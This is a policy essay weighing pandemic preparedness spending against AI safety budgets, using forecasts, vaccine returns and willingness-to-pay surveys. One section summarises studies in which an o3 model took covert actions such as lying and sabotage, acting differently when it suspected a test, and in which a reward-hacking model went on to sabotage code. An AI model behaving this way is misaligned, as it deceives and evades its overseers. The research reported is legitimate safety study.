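Engineered pathogens have no historical record. Madhav and colleagues leave out bioterrorism and laboratory accidents, and an epidemic record that ends in 1945 predates modern genetic engineering. REPPARE points out that COVID-19 doesn't belong in a model of natural outbreaks if it escaped from a laboratory, which remains in dispute. Ord's estimate of 3% per century for an engineered pandemic is a judgement, like the 10% for AI. Pandemic odds are therefore well known only for ordinary pandemics, not for the engineered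 ones that most resemble an AI catastrophe.

### What the AI forecasts measure

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year, and gave random groups different wordings. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

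About 68% of the researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

These answers are hard to use in a budget formula. Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, so 5% is not the probability of mass death. The question also had no deadline, but a budget formula requires a probability over a set period. The mean is three times the median, so using the mean instead of the median triples the justified spending.

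The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. They gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

Lashkari also points to other possible biases, such as a tendency to push small probabilities towards the middle of the scale. A researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely may type 1% without considering whether it should be 0.001%. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who complained that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective.

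In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

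The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The debate did little to close the gap. Individual answers on extinction varied far more than the medians did, and the middle 90% of nonzero answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The newest large forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers much smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel how likely it was that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

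| Who | What counted | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 12% |
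| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 70% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

The 70% is not comparable to the odds of another COVID-19, because a bus crash can kill 50 people and a cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone. The superforecasters gave the higher number here, so they do not seem to think AI is harmless. Their disagreement with the experts may be mostly about whether the harm could grow to the scale of mass death.

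Even careful readers can mistake what a forecast measures. Experts on the institute's panel predicted that 23% of the panel would later say that a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 best matched events. The institute's report presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel.

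Estimates from smaller surveys can vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found an average estimate of about 50% among attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, before the talks began. People who attend such events are more worried than most.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that prominent researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI range from almost zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). The paper's survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, which might explain why some of them aren't worried. But people who study AI safety may have chosen the field because they were already worried, so their higher estimates are not obviously more reliable.

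### How well have these forecasters predicted AI?

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100, and a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of who was right. If one forecaster put the ten-year risk at 0.1% and another put it at 10%, they gave a decade without a catastrophe chances of 99.9% and 90%. Such a decade would therefore favour the first forecast by only 1.11 to 1.

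Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and so far progress has mostly been faster than forecast. In 2022, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace and colleagues found that this date had moved to 2047. The expected dates for 21 of 32 narrower milestones also moved earlier, while 11 moved later.

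The tournament offers a more direct test of its forecasters. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups did badly, but the superforecasters did worse, which weakens the case for trusting them over the experts on AI.

The chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then causes one. The record shows that forecasters underestimated the first, but it is little evidence about whether they also underestimated the second. The institute found that participants who did better on short-term questions did not hold systematically different views of the long-term risk.

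Faster progress can still change a budget because it brings the risk forward. Spread evenly to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade. If powerful AI arrives in the next ten years and half of the total risk falls in that period, the risk for the decade is 0.19%, almost four times as high. For the experts' 3%, the same adjustment raises the decade's risk from 0.4% to 1.5%. A government could accept either group's total and still have good reason to spend much more now than an even spread would suggest.

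### Setting a budget when the odds are in dispute

Suppose that a government has two advisers on AI. One puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 0.1% and the other at 10%. If the government thinks each is equally likely to be right, the obvious approach is to average them:

*(0.1% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 5.05%*

The second adviser's estimate accounts for 99% of the total. If the first adviser cut their estimate to zero, the average would fall only to 5%. If the second adviser cut theirs to 5%, the average would fall by about half, to 2.55%. Even if the government gave the second adviser only a one in ten chance of being right, the weighted average would be 1.09%, almost eleven times the first adviser's estimate.

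The arithmetic is correct. For 340 million Americans, the two estimates imply 340,000 and 34 million expected deaths, and a government that can't choose between them should expect about 17 million. But averaging gives a lot of influence to whoever makes the highest estimate. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product, which is 1% here. For a government that considers both advisers equally likely to be right, though, the expected risk is the arithmetic mean.

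A more cautious government could plan for the worst estimate it finds credible. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds on top of any dislike of the risk itself. Lashkari suggests it as an alternative to how Jones treats uncertainty. The government finds each possible budget's worst result across all credible sets of odds, then chooses the budget whose worst result is best. If the advisers disagree only about the size of the risk, the government acts as though the risk were 10%.

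Some people who study pandemics reason similarly. Cirillo and Taleb want precaution to guide policy on risks that are extreme and systemic, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues for a precautionary but proportionate approach to pandemics, partly because of the limits of cost-benefit analysis. It is hard to decide which estimates count as credible. If Yampolskiy's 99% is credible, it replaces the 10%, and almost no budget would be too large.

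The opposite approach is to discount claims that have no track record. A government can't spend 5% of its income on every possible disaster that somebody takes seriously, and AI forecasters have a poor record on AI. But no new technology has a record of catastrophes until it causes one, so a government that followed this approach strictly in 1940 would have ignored nuclear weapons.

A fair comparison applies the same rule to both risks. For pandemics, the table's low estimate is 120,000 American deaths per decade from events like COVID-19, and its high estimate is 710,000, from Madhav and colleagues. For AI, the table uses the two advisers' estimates. The last column takes the $3.8 billion a year that the United States spends on pandemic preparedness and scales it up in proportion to expected deaths, which assumes that spending on AI safety works as well as spending on pandemic preparedness.

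| Rule | Expected pandemic deaths | Expected AI deaths | AI budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the estimates | 415,000 | 17 million | $160 billion |
| Plan for the worst credible estimate | 710,000 | 34 million | $180 billion |
| Count deaths without a precedent at one tenth | 179,000 | 1.7 million | $36 billion |
| Ignore deaths without a precedent | 120,000 | 0 | $0 |

Averaging the two estimates and planning for the worst give almost the same answer, because the average is at least half the higher estimate and planning for the worst raises the pandemic figure too. If engineered pandemics were added at Ord's odds and assumed to kill everyone as well, the pandemic figure would rise further and the worst-case AI budget would fall to about $75 billion. How heavily a government discounts unprecedented deaths matters much more. With a discount of nine tenths, it would still spend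 almost ten times as much on AI as on pandemics, but if it ignored those deaths altogether, it would spend nothing on AI.

The effect of safety spending on the risk is also in dispute. Suppose it is credible that the risk is 10% and that safety spending does nothing to reduce it. The worst case for any budget above zero is then that the money is wasted and the risk stays at 10%. A larger budget wastes more money in that case, so a government that judges budgets only by their worst case would spend nothing on AI safety.

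## What extra spending achieves against each risk

Pandemic spending can clearly save lives, since COVID-19 vaccines prevented millions of deaths in their first year of use. AI safety spending has no comparable record. But a government setting a budget needs to know how much good an additional dollar would do, and the pandemic evidence on that question is weaker than the vaccines' success suggests.

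### Deaths that vaccines prevented

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries between December 2020 and December 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's reported COVID-19 deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. Fitting the model to excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) raised the estimate to 19.8 million. That is 63% of the COVID-19 deaths that would have occurred without vaccines, according to *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota.

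In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated a far lower 2.5 million deaths averted, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. According to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*, their estimate runs to 2024. That is almost three more years than the higher estimates cover, so the disagreement is even larger than the difference between the totals.

Part of the gap may come from assumptions about a world without vaccines. The higher estimates assume that people would have taken the same precautions, and governments kept the same restrictions, as they actually did. But people would probably have become more careful as deaths rose. That would have saved some of the lives attributed to vaccines, but more schools and businesses would have closed.

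*Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) compares the version of the model that estimates 19.8 million deaths averted with the about $79.4 billion the world spent on developing, making and delivering the vaccines. It estimates a return of $60 per dollar using what health systems typically pay to gain a year of healthy life, and $809 using the value of a statistical life. Two of the researchers also worked on the original model.

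The vaccines cost about $4,000 per death prevented if they prevented 19.8 million deaths, and about $32,000 if they prevented 2.5 million. Including doses given after 2021 would raise the $32,000 figure, but it would stay below $100,000 even if those doses tripled the total cost.

The disagreement is larger when measured in years of life instead of deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that vaccines saved 14.8 million years of life, about six per death prevented, because 90% of the people saved were 60 or older. Benjamin and colleagues estimate 353 million years, or about 18 per death. If their most cautious undiscounted benefits were reduced in proportion to the gap between these two totals, vaccines would still be a good investment, but each dollar would return about $3.40 instead of $81.

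Nearly all of this money paid for response rather than preparedness. Benjamin and colleagues leave out the cost of basic research done before the pandemic, because nobody could recover it in 2020. The vaccines would not have arrived so quickly without that research, so some of the return is due to earlier spending, though no one has worked out how much.

### Buying vaccine factories before a pandemic

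*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) proposes that the world spend $60 billion on vaccine factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year to maintain them. In a pandemic, this would allow the world to vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if it started building only after the outbreak.

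The comparison is demanding because, in the alternative, governments still build as many factories as they can once the pandemic starts. The advance programme costs $35 billion more in expectation, counting everything up to and including the next pandemic, and brings $539 billion more in benefits, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent.

Glennerster and colleagues also tried smaller and larger programmes. The last column of the table shows each increase in the net gain divided by the increase in up-front spending.

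| Up-front spending | Net gain over waiting | Extra net gain per extra up-front dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $303 billion | $10 |
| $60 billion | $504 billion | $7 |
| $113 billion | $705 billion | $4 |

Returns diminish, but slowly. Nobody has been able to draw up a table like this for AI safety.

Glennerster and colleagues also changed their assumptions one at a time, and the programme became worse than waiting only at extreme values. For example, pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than they estimate, or vaccines would have to prevent just 3% of the remaining harm instead of 50%. But these tests all keep the model's structure, and real factories can fail to deliver. During COVID-19, Emergent BioSolutions could not honour its contracts to supply reserve capacity because it had contaminated the vaccine.

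In one of the tests, the programme still beats waiting when the value of a life is set to zero, because it prevents so much lost output and lost schooling. A government that buys vaccine capacity may therefore be protecting its economy, in which case a value per life inferred from that purchase would be too high. But a low value on lives can't explain a government's refusal to buy it. Such a government must doubt the estimates, hope that other countries will pay, or care little about benefits that arrive after the next election, so a small pandemic budget is poor evidence of how much a society values lives.

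### Did prepared countries lose fewer people?

The estimated return on building factories in advance comes from a model. COVID-19 provided something closer to a test of preparedness, because experts had scored countries on it just before the pandemic began. The best-known scores come from the Global Health Security Index, which rates how well each country can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

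Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between countries' scores and either how fast they detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and Britain for longer and found that the correlation between the index and death rates depended on the cutoff date. Early in the pandemic, the better-prepared countries had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so the better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

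Well-prepared countries are also better at finding their own cases, which distorts comparisons based on reported cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for this. Among countries with similar incomes, preparedness scores had no relationship with reported cases. After the correction, a 10% higher score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections 100 days after a country's first case and 9.1% fewer after 300 days.

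Measuring excess deaths avoids the reporting problem, since countries count deaths whatever the cause. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But rich countries had both better scores and fewer excess deaths, and when Jang and colleagues looked at rich and emerging economies separately, the relationship was mostly no longer statistically significant.

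Two parts of the index, early detection and the "risk environment", did predict lower excess mortality in 2021. A government can buy early detection, but the risk environment reflects conditions that a health ministry cannot buy, such as the strength of a country's institutions.

Comparing American states removes some of the differences between countries, but the results are no clearer. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, found that states rated as better prepared reported more COVID-19 deaths in the first months of the pandemic. Later in 2020, higher scores on one of the study's two preparedness indices were associated with lower excess mortality. The study found no other significant associations.

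*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argues against discarding the indices over results like these, partly because cumulative cases or deaths on a fixed date are a crude measure of how well a country coped. That seems right, but it doesn't show that preparedness works.

None of these studies isolates the effect of spending. A country can score well because it is rich or because it wrote good plans years ago, and the studies can't separate those causes from last year's budget. A comparison of 59 countries is also too imprecise to detect a 3% reduction in deaths, because age, health and luck make death rates vary between countries by much more than that. Yet the main American preparedness budget pays for itself if it prevents about 3% of expected pandemic deaths.

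The case that pandemic spending works is therefore strong for particular tools, especially vaccines, but surprisingly weak for preparedness budgets as a whole. So AI safety spending has to meet a lower standard than people tend to assume when they compare it with pandemic spending.

### What AI safety researchers can measure

Nobody directly observes the deaths that a vaccine prevents, but researchers can estimate them using data from real epidemics. No AI catastrophe has provided comparable data, so researchers measure substitutes, mostly how often a model misbehaves in tests.

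One substitute is deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason, before acting, about a written rule against covert actions, such as lying to the user or secretly sabotaging a task. Across more than 180 test situations unlike those in its training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

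The training made covert actions much rarer, but some of that improvement may disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking. Its written reasoning often showed that it suspected a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself made covert actions rarer. The model is also long out of date, and the experiment can't show whether the same training would work on a much more capable one.

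Cheating is another substitute, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic, gives reason for caution about relying on it. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks with automatic marking that it could fool. Once it had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When they asked it to work on their own project's code, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

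When the training was repeated with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated on over 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Someone tracking only the cheating rate would have missed this improvement.

Measures against misuse have also shown large effects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu et al., 2025) reports that filters cut the success rate of automated attempts to extract weapons information from 86% to 4.4%.

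These results have some bearing on catastrophe, because a model that deceives its developers is more likely to slip past their safeguards. Less deception should therefore mean less danger, but nobody knows how much less. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism, but not a number a regulator can rely on.

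### How much a budget has to achieve

A government can calculate how many expected deaths its spending must prevent to break even, even without an estimate of how effective that spending is. Suppose there is a 1% chance over ten years that AI kills all 340 million Americans. That is 3.4 million expected deaths, or 340,000 a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, spending must prevent one expected death per $10 million to break even.

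| AI safety budget per year | Expected lives it must save | Share of the year's expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 0.0003% |
| $100 million | 10 | 0.003% |
| $1 billion | 100 | 0.03% |
| $10 billion | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| $300 billion (1% of GDP) | 30,000 | 9% |

The top row is the current budget of the American AI centre. Even if the centre had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing any good, it would need to remove 0.3% of the risk if it succeeded to justify that budget, which is still a modest amount. Doubts about effectiveness are a weak objection to a budget this small because only extreme doubts would change the answer.

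The same doubts rule out the programme in the bottom row, which costs 1% of GDP. If it has a one in ten chance of working, it would have to remove 88% of the risk when it works to justify its cost. With a 50% chance, it would have to remove 18%. Under Jones's assumption about effectiveness, ten years of spending at this rate would remove only about 3%.

The experiment on deception shows how this plays out. Imagine that a quarter of the catastrophe risk comes from covert behaviour of the kind o3 showed, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that similar training works as well on the models that turn out to matter. Both numbers are invented. The training cut covert actions by 97%, so the expected reduction in risk is

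*25% × 1% × 97% = 0.24%*

That would save about 820 expected lives a year and justify spending about $8 billion a year, which is hundreds of times the centre's current funding but under 3% of the $300 billion.

The reduction needed also depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 0.1% per decade, the $10 million budget has to remove 0.003% of it to pay for itself, while the $300 billion budget has to remove 88%. If the risk is below about 0.09%, a budget of 1% of GDP could not pay for itself even if it eliminated the risk.

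The top row gives only limited support for funding the centre, for two reasons. First, the same arithmetic would approve $10 million for thousands of other schemes with a tiny chance of preventing a disaster, so passing the test does not make the centre a better use of money than those schemes. Second, even a small programme could raise the risk, and this is the sceptic's best argument against a cheap one. If the centre approved a dangerous model and a company released that model sooner as a result, the risk would rise, and an increase of 0.0003% is as easy to imagine as a decrease of 0.0003%.

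### How quickly money can turn into safety

Even a good programme cannot always use extra money quickly. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that, once a pandemic has started, the world could install capacity for at most 4.5 billion vaccine courses a year, however much it was willing to pay. Their six-month target requires 15.7 billion. This limit is the main reason for building capacity in advance.

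AI safety research probably has a similar limit, although nobody has estimated it. Money can buy computing power, but Gan notes that companies usually order it under multi-year contracts signed well before they use it. Companies could still shift some of their existing computing power to safety, since safety used only about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026.

More computing power also may not speed up safety research much. In Gan's scenario, a company starts with 5% of its computing power on safety. Doubling that share makes it learn only about a fifth faster, and moving every chip to safety, a twentyfold increase, makes it learn 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumed these diminishing returns rather than measuring them, but planning a sudden expansion requires some such assumption, and it is hard to believe that twenty times the resources would give twenty times the progress.

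Skilled people may be scarcer than chips. Representative Jay Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew how much money the American centre needed, and he was also unsure how many technical experts it should hire. Roll Call reports that he offered an amendment to remove a cap on the number of experts, but withdrew it along with his amendment for $100 million a year.

He is unsure what the centre needs to carry out its tests, which is an easier question to resolve than how the tests affect the chance of catastrophe. This uncertainty is no reason to refuse $100 million, which would have to remove only 0.003% of a 1% risk to be worth spending. But it does show that the government is far from being able to plan a budget a thousand times larger.

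### Paying with slower progress

A government could also reduce the danger by slowing AI development. Like a lockdown, this needs little public money but sacrifices economic output. The delay is useful only if safety research makes progress in the meantime, as vaccine development did in 2020.

Gan divides the danger into two parts. The danger from having a powerful AI model in use grows every month, while the danger from training a stronger one depends on how much stronger it is, not on how long the training takes. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so it helps only if researchers learn enough in the extra months to outweigh the longer exposure.

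With the research productivity that Gan assumes, slowing capability research lowers the risk even if nothing is added to safety research. If research were less than about a sixth as productive, the same slowdown would raise the risk.

Gan's most ambitious policy is a pause followed by a catch-up. The company first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops AI at the pace it would have kept without the pause. This is possible because its computing power doubles every six months. After a year's delay, an eighth of its computing power equals half of what it had at the start, which leaves much of the rest for safety.

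This policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. That includes all of the value from the first two years, which is an extreme form of lockdown.

Suppose regulators want to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1% a month and delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without protection, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the permitted delay adds 12, so researchers have 30 months. Regulators can therefore meet both limits only if research is at least 17/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes, and a practical policy needs somewhat more than that. If research is half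 as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

All these results depend on assumed risks. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25%. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another of the group's judgements. Gan therefore assumes how effective slowing down is, rather than deriving it from the model. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which might not kill anyone.

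Gan measures the value of AI services with an index, so any dollar figure for the cost of a slowdown is a rough conversion. If AI services were worth 5% of American GDP over the five years, losing 13% of them would cost about $200 billion a year, or $1 trillion in total. To break even at $10 million per life, the slowdown would have to remove about 3% of a 1% risk of extinction. If AI services were worth 30% of GDP, the slowdown would have to remove 17% of that risk. The yearly cost would then be 3.9% of GDP, almost exactly what the United States lost during COVID-19, and the loss would last five years.

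Slowing AI may do harm beyond lost output. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* mentions an earlier finding by Jones that if AI lowers ordinary mortality, for example by curing diseases, it can be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it. A slowdown would delay those cures, and the deaths of people waiting for them would count against it. Lockdowns had the same problem when they led patients to put off treatment.

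A government may be able to get much of the benefit without slowing AI. In Gan's scenario where the risk falls from 75% to 51%, all the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, so no new model is delayed. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. This comparison covers modest sacrifices, worth about two months of AI services. As the sacrifice grows, customers have less left to give up, and slowing research becomes a smaller loss than taking more from them.

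Competition between companies could matter more than either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models companies that race partly to win the market and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates. The contest for the market accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing in the 75% scenario, and 44% in the 25% scenario. A safety budget does nothing about this contest, and neither does the accord that the White House reached with AI companies in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

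### Finding out before spending more

If the main objection to a large budget is that nobody knows whether it would work, a government could spend a small amount to find out. Suppose a programme costs $300 billion a year for ten years and has a one in three chance of removing 20% of a 1% extinction risk. That reduction would be worth $6.8 trillion, but if the programme fails, it achieves nothing. Paying for all of it now loses $730 billion in expectation.

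The government could instead spend $10 billion on a trial in the first year, and fund the remaining nine years only if the trial succeeds. The programme would then remove at most 18% of the risk, because it would start a year late. All these numbers are invented.

| Plan | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Fund the whole programme now | −$730 billion |
| Trial that is always right | +$1,130 billion |
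| Trial that is right 80% of the time | +$540 billion |
| Trial that is right half the time | −$10 billion |

An accurate trial can turn a poor investment into a very good one, because the government can stop before it wastes most of the money. But the trial has value only if it is right more than about 61% of the time. Below that, the programme would lose money on average even after a positive result, so the government would ignore the result.

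The substitute measures don't show how much AI safety spending reduces the risk of catastrophe. A year of research might show that a method lowers deception from 13% to 0.4% in tests, and the government would still not know whether it had removed 20% of the catastrophe risk or none. Pandemic programmes are easier to try out. A government can check whether a new detection network detects ordinary flu outbreaks early, and a reserve factory can make other vaccines between pandemics. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to check whether methods that worked on one generation of models still work on the next, in tests that the developers have not seen. This would show whether the benefits of safety research last, though not how much they reduce the risk of catastrophe.

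Better evidence about how productive safety research is could be very valuable. In Gan's scenario, regulators who want a guarantee without knowing this have to give up 13% of five years of AI services. If they knew that the research was as productive as Gan assumes, they could have the same guarantee by giving up 4.1%.

Waiting for evidence also has a downside, because safety knowledge gained early protects every later model. Gan therefore finds that safety should get its largest share of computing power, relative to customers, near the start. Gan also finds that choosing a fixed division of computing power before knowing how safety research works does little harm, unless the research also makes AI more capable. This is a reason to act before information is perfect, but it doesn't settle how much to spend in total, where uncertainty does the most harm.

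There is a reasonable case for increasing AI safety budgets in steps, from $10 million to $100 million and then to billions, with each increase depending on the lessons from the previous one. This only works if somebody records and shares those lessons. The American centre would be the natural place to start, but it has stopped publishing its research.

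## What people say they would pay and how they vote

A trial programme can show a government what its safety spending achieves, but not how much its citizens would give up for a lower risk. Several economists have asked people this about pandemics, and the answers are evidence of whether small preparedness budgets reflect what people want.

### A price for early warning

In early 2018, about 3,100 people in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands took an online survey about an international system to detect and contain outbreaks. They stated the most they would pay in a monthly tax to fund the system. Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2021), in *Did the COVID-19 pandemic change the willingness to pay*, put the same question to almost 4,000 people in the same countries two years later, mostly over the last weekend of March 2020.

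The average offer rose from €20 a month to €28, and the median from €9 to €13. The median is more useful for predicting political support, because it is the largest tax that half of the respondents would accept. These figures exclude people who offered nothing because they thought the system was the government's job, and people who offered more than 5% of their household income.

Changes in the amounts people offered to pay did not closely follow the severity of the outbreak. Offers almost doubled in Denmark but rose only modestly in northern Italy, then the worst-hit area in the survey. The 650 people who answered in both years offered about the same as before, or less. They were poorer than the other respondents and had less experience of outbreaks, so they may not be typical.

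Himmler and colleagues estimate that the six countries together would have accepted about €6.0 billion a year in extra tax in 2018 and €7.8 billion in 2020. They used median offers and assumed that only about half of households would pay. These countries have roughly 240 million people, so the totals equal €25 to €32 per head for a warning system alone. The United States spends about $11 per head on its four main preparedness budget lines.

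An American poll from October 2020 supports the same conclusion. Medical Xpress' *Americans agree* (2020) reports that 71% were willing to pay $1 more a week in taxes for an emergency public health fund. If all of the roughly 130 million US households paid that, the fund would raise almost $7 billion a year, nearly twice the four budget lines. But the advocacy group Research!America commissioned the poll during a wave of infections. The question was also hypothetical, and people often say in surveys that they would pay more than they really would.

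In a third study, *Preparing for future pandemics*, Lancsar, Huynh and colleagues (2023) asked about deaths instead of a system. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between packages of outcomes and researchers infer how they trade one outcome against another, in this case lost GDP against deaths. Taxpayers would give up $3.9 million of GDP per death avoided in Canada, $4.4 million in Britain, $5.6 million in the United States and $7.2 million in Australia. According to Harvard CHDS's *Preparing for Future Pandemics*, a summary of a seminar by Lancsar, these figures are higher than the value of a statistical life that each government normally uses, except in the United States.

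The American figure of $5.6 million per life is a little over half the official $10 million, and four to five times the $1.1 million to $1.4 million that the economic losses of COVID-19 imply. It is probably the best stated value to use in the AI formula, because it already has the right units. At this value, a $10 billion AI safety budget would have to remove about 0.5% of a 1% ten-year extinction risk each year to break even, compared with 0.3% at the official value.

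### Offers that barely respond to the size of the benefit

The early-warning surveys can't provide a value per life. Respondents in 2018 were asked several times what they would pay for the system, for different risks and diseases. *Willingness to pay for health gains* (Perry-Duxbury, Himmler and colleagues, 2022) compared their answers.

| What infection would cause | How far the system cuts the risk | Average offer per month |
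|---|---|---|
| A year of worse health | from 4% to 2% | €17.35 |
| A year of worse health | from 4% to 0% | €20.29 |
| A year of worse health | from 60% to 20% | €20.25 |
| Immediate death | from 4% to 2% | €17.76 |
| Immediate death | from 60% to 20% | €24.23 |

The amounts people offered showed what economists call insensitivity to scope. People offered only 36% more to cut the risk of death by 40 percentage points than to cut it by 2 points, although the larger cut saves twenty times as many lives. They offered almost the same to avoid a 2% chance of dying as to avoid a 2% chance of a bad year.

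If households paid for one year, their answers would imply a value per life of about €10,700 for the smaller cut in the risk of death and about €730 for the larger one. If they paid for forty years, the values would be about €430,000 and €29,000. A typical European almost certainly would not accept a 40% chance of immediate death to save €25 a month. Lack of money can't explain the answers, since €24.23 is less than 1% of the average household income in the sample.

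Perry-Duxbury and colleagues calculated the value of a year of healthy life that each answer implies. It was about €30,000 in the first row of the table and €25 in the last. They then corrected for the common tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One version of this correction changed the two values to about €17,000 and €40, which are still far apart.

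Part of the problem may be anchoring. Respondents all priced the system for the risk in the first row before seeing the others, and may have stayed close to their first answer. The survey never varied the order, so it is impossible to tell how much this mattered. People may also have been expressing approval of a good cause by naming a price that felt reasonable for one.

Willingness to pay also rises much less than the benefit for products that people would buy for themselves. *Willingness to Pay for a Hypothetical COVID-19 Vaccine in the United States* (Catma and Varol, 2021) surveyed 1,285 Americans in November 2020. A vaccine that was 95% effective for three years was worth about $319 to them, roughly 35% more than one that was 50% effective for one year. The better vaccine gives 5.7 times as much protection, measured as effectiveness multiplied by duration.

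The case for a large AI safety budget depends on multiplying a value per life by a very large number of expected deaths, and stated willingness to pay is least reliable when that number is so large. People who answer surveys don't multiply in this way, so the total they would offer to prevent an extinction might be close to what they would offer to prevent a bad flu season.

### Nobody has asked the same question about AI

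No survey appears to have asked a representative sample what they would pay to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* derives willingness to pay from a model, not from people's answers. No stated value for reducing this risk is good enough to compare with the pandemic studies.

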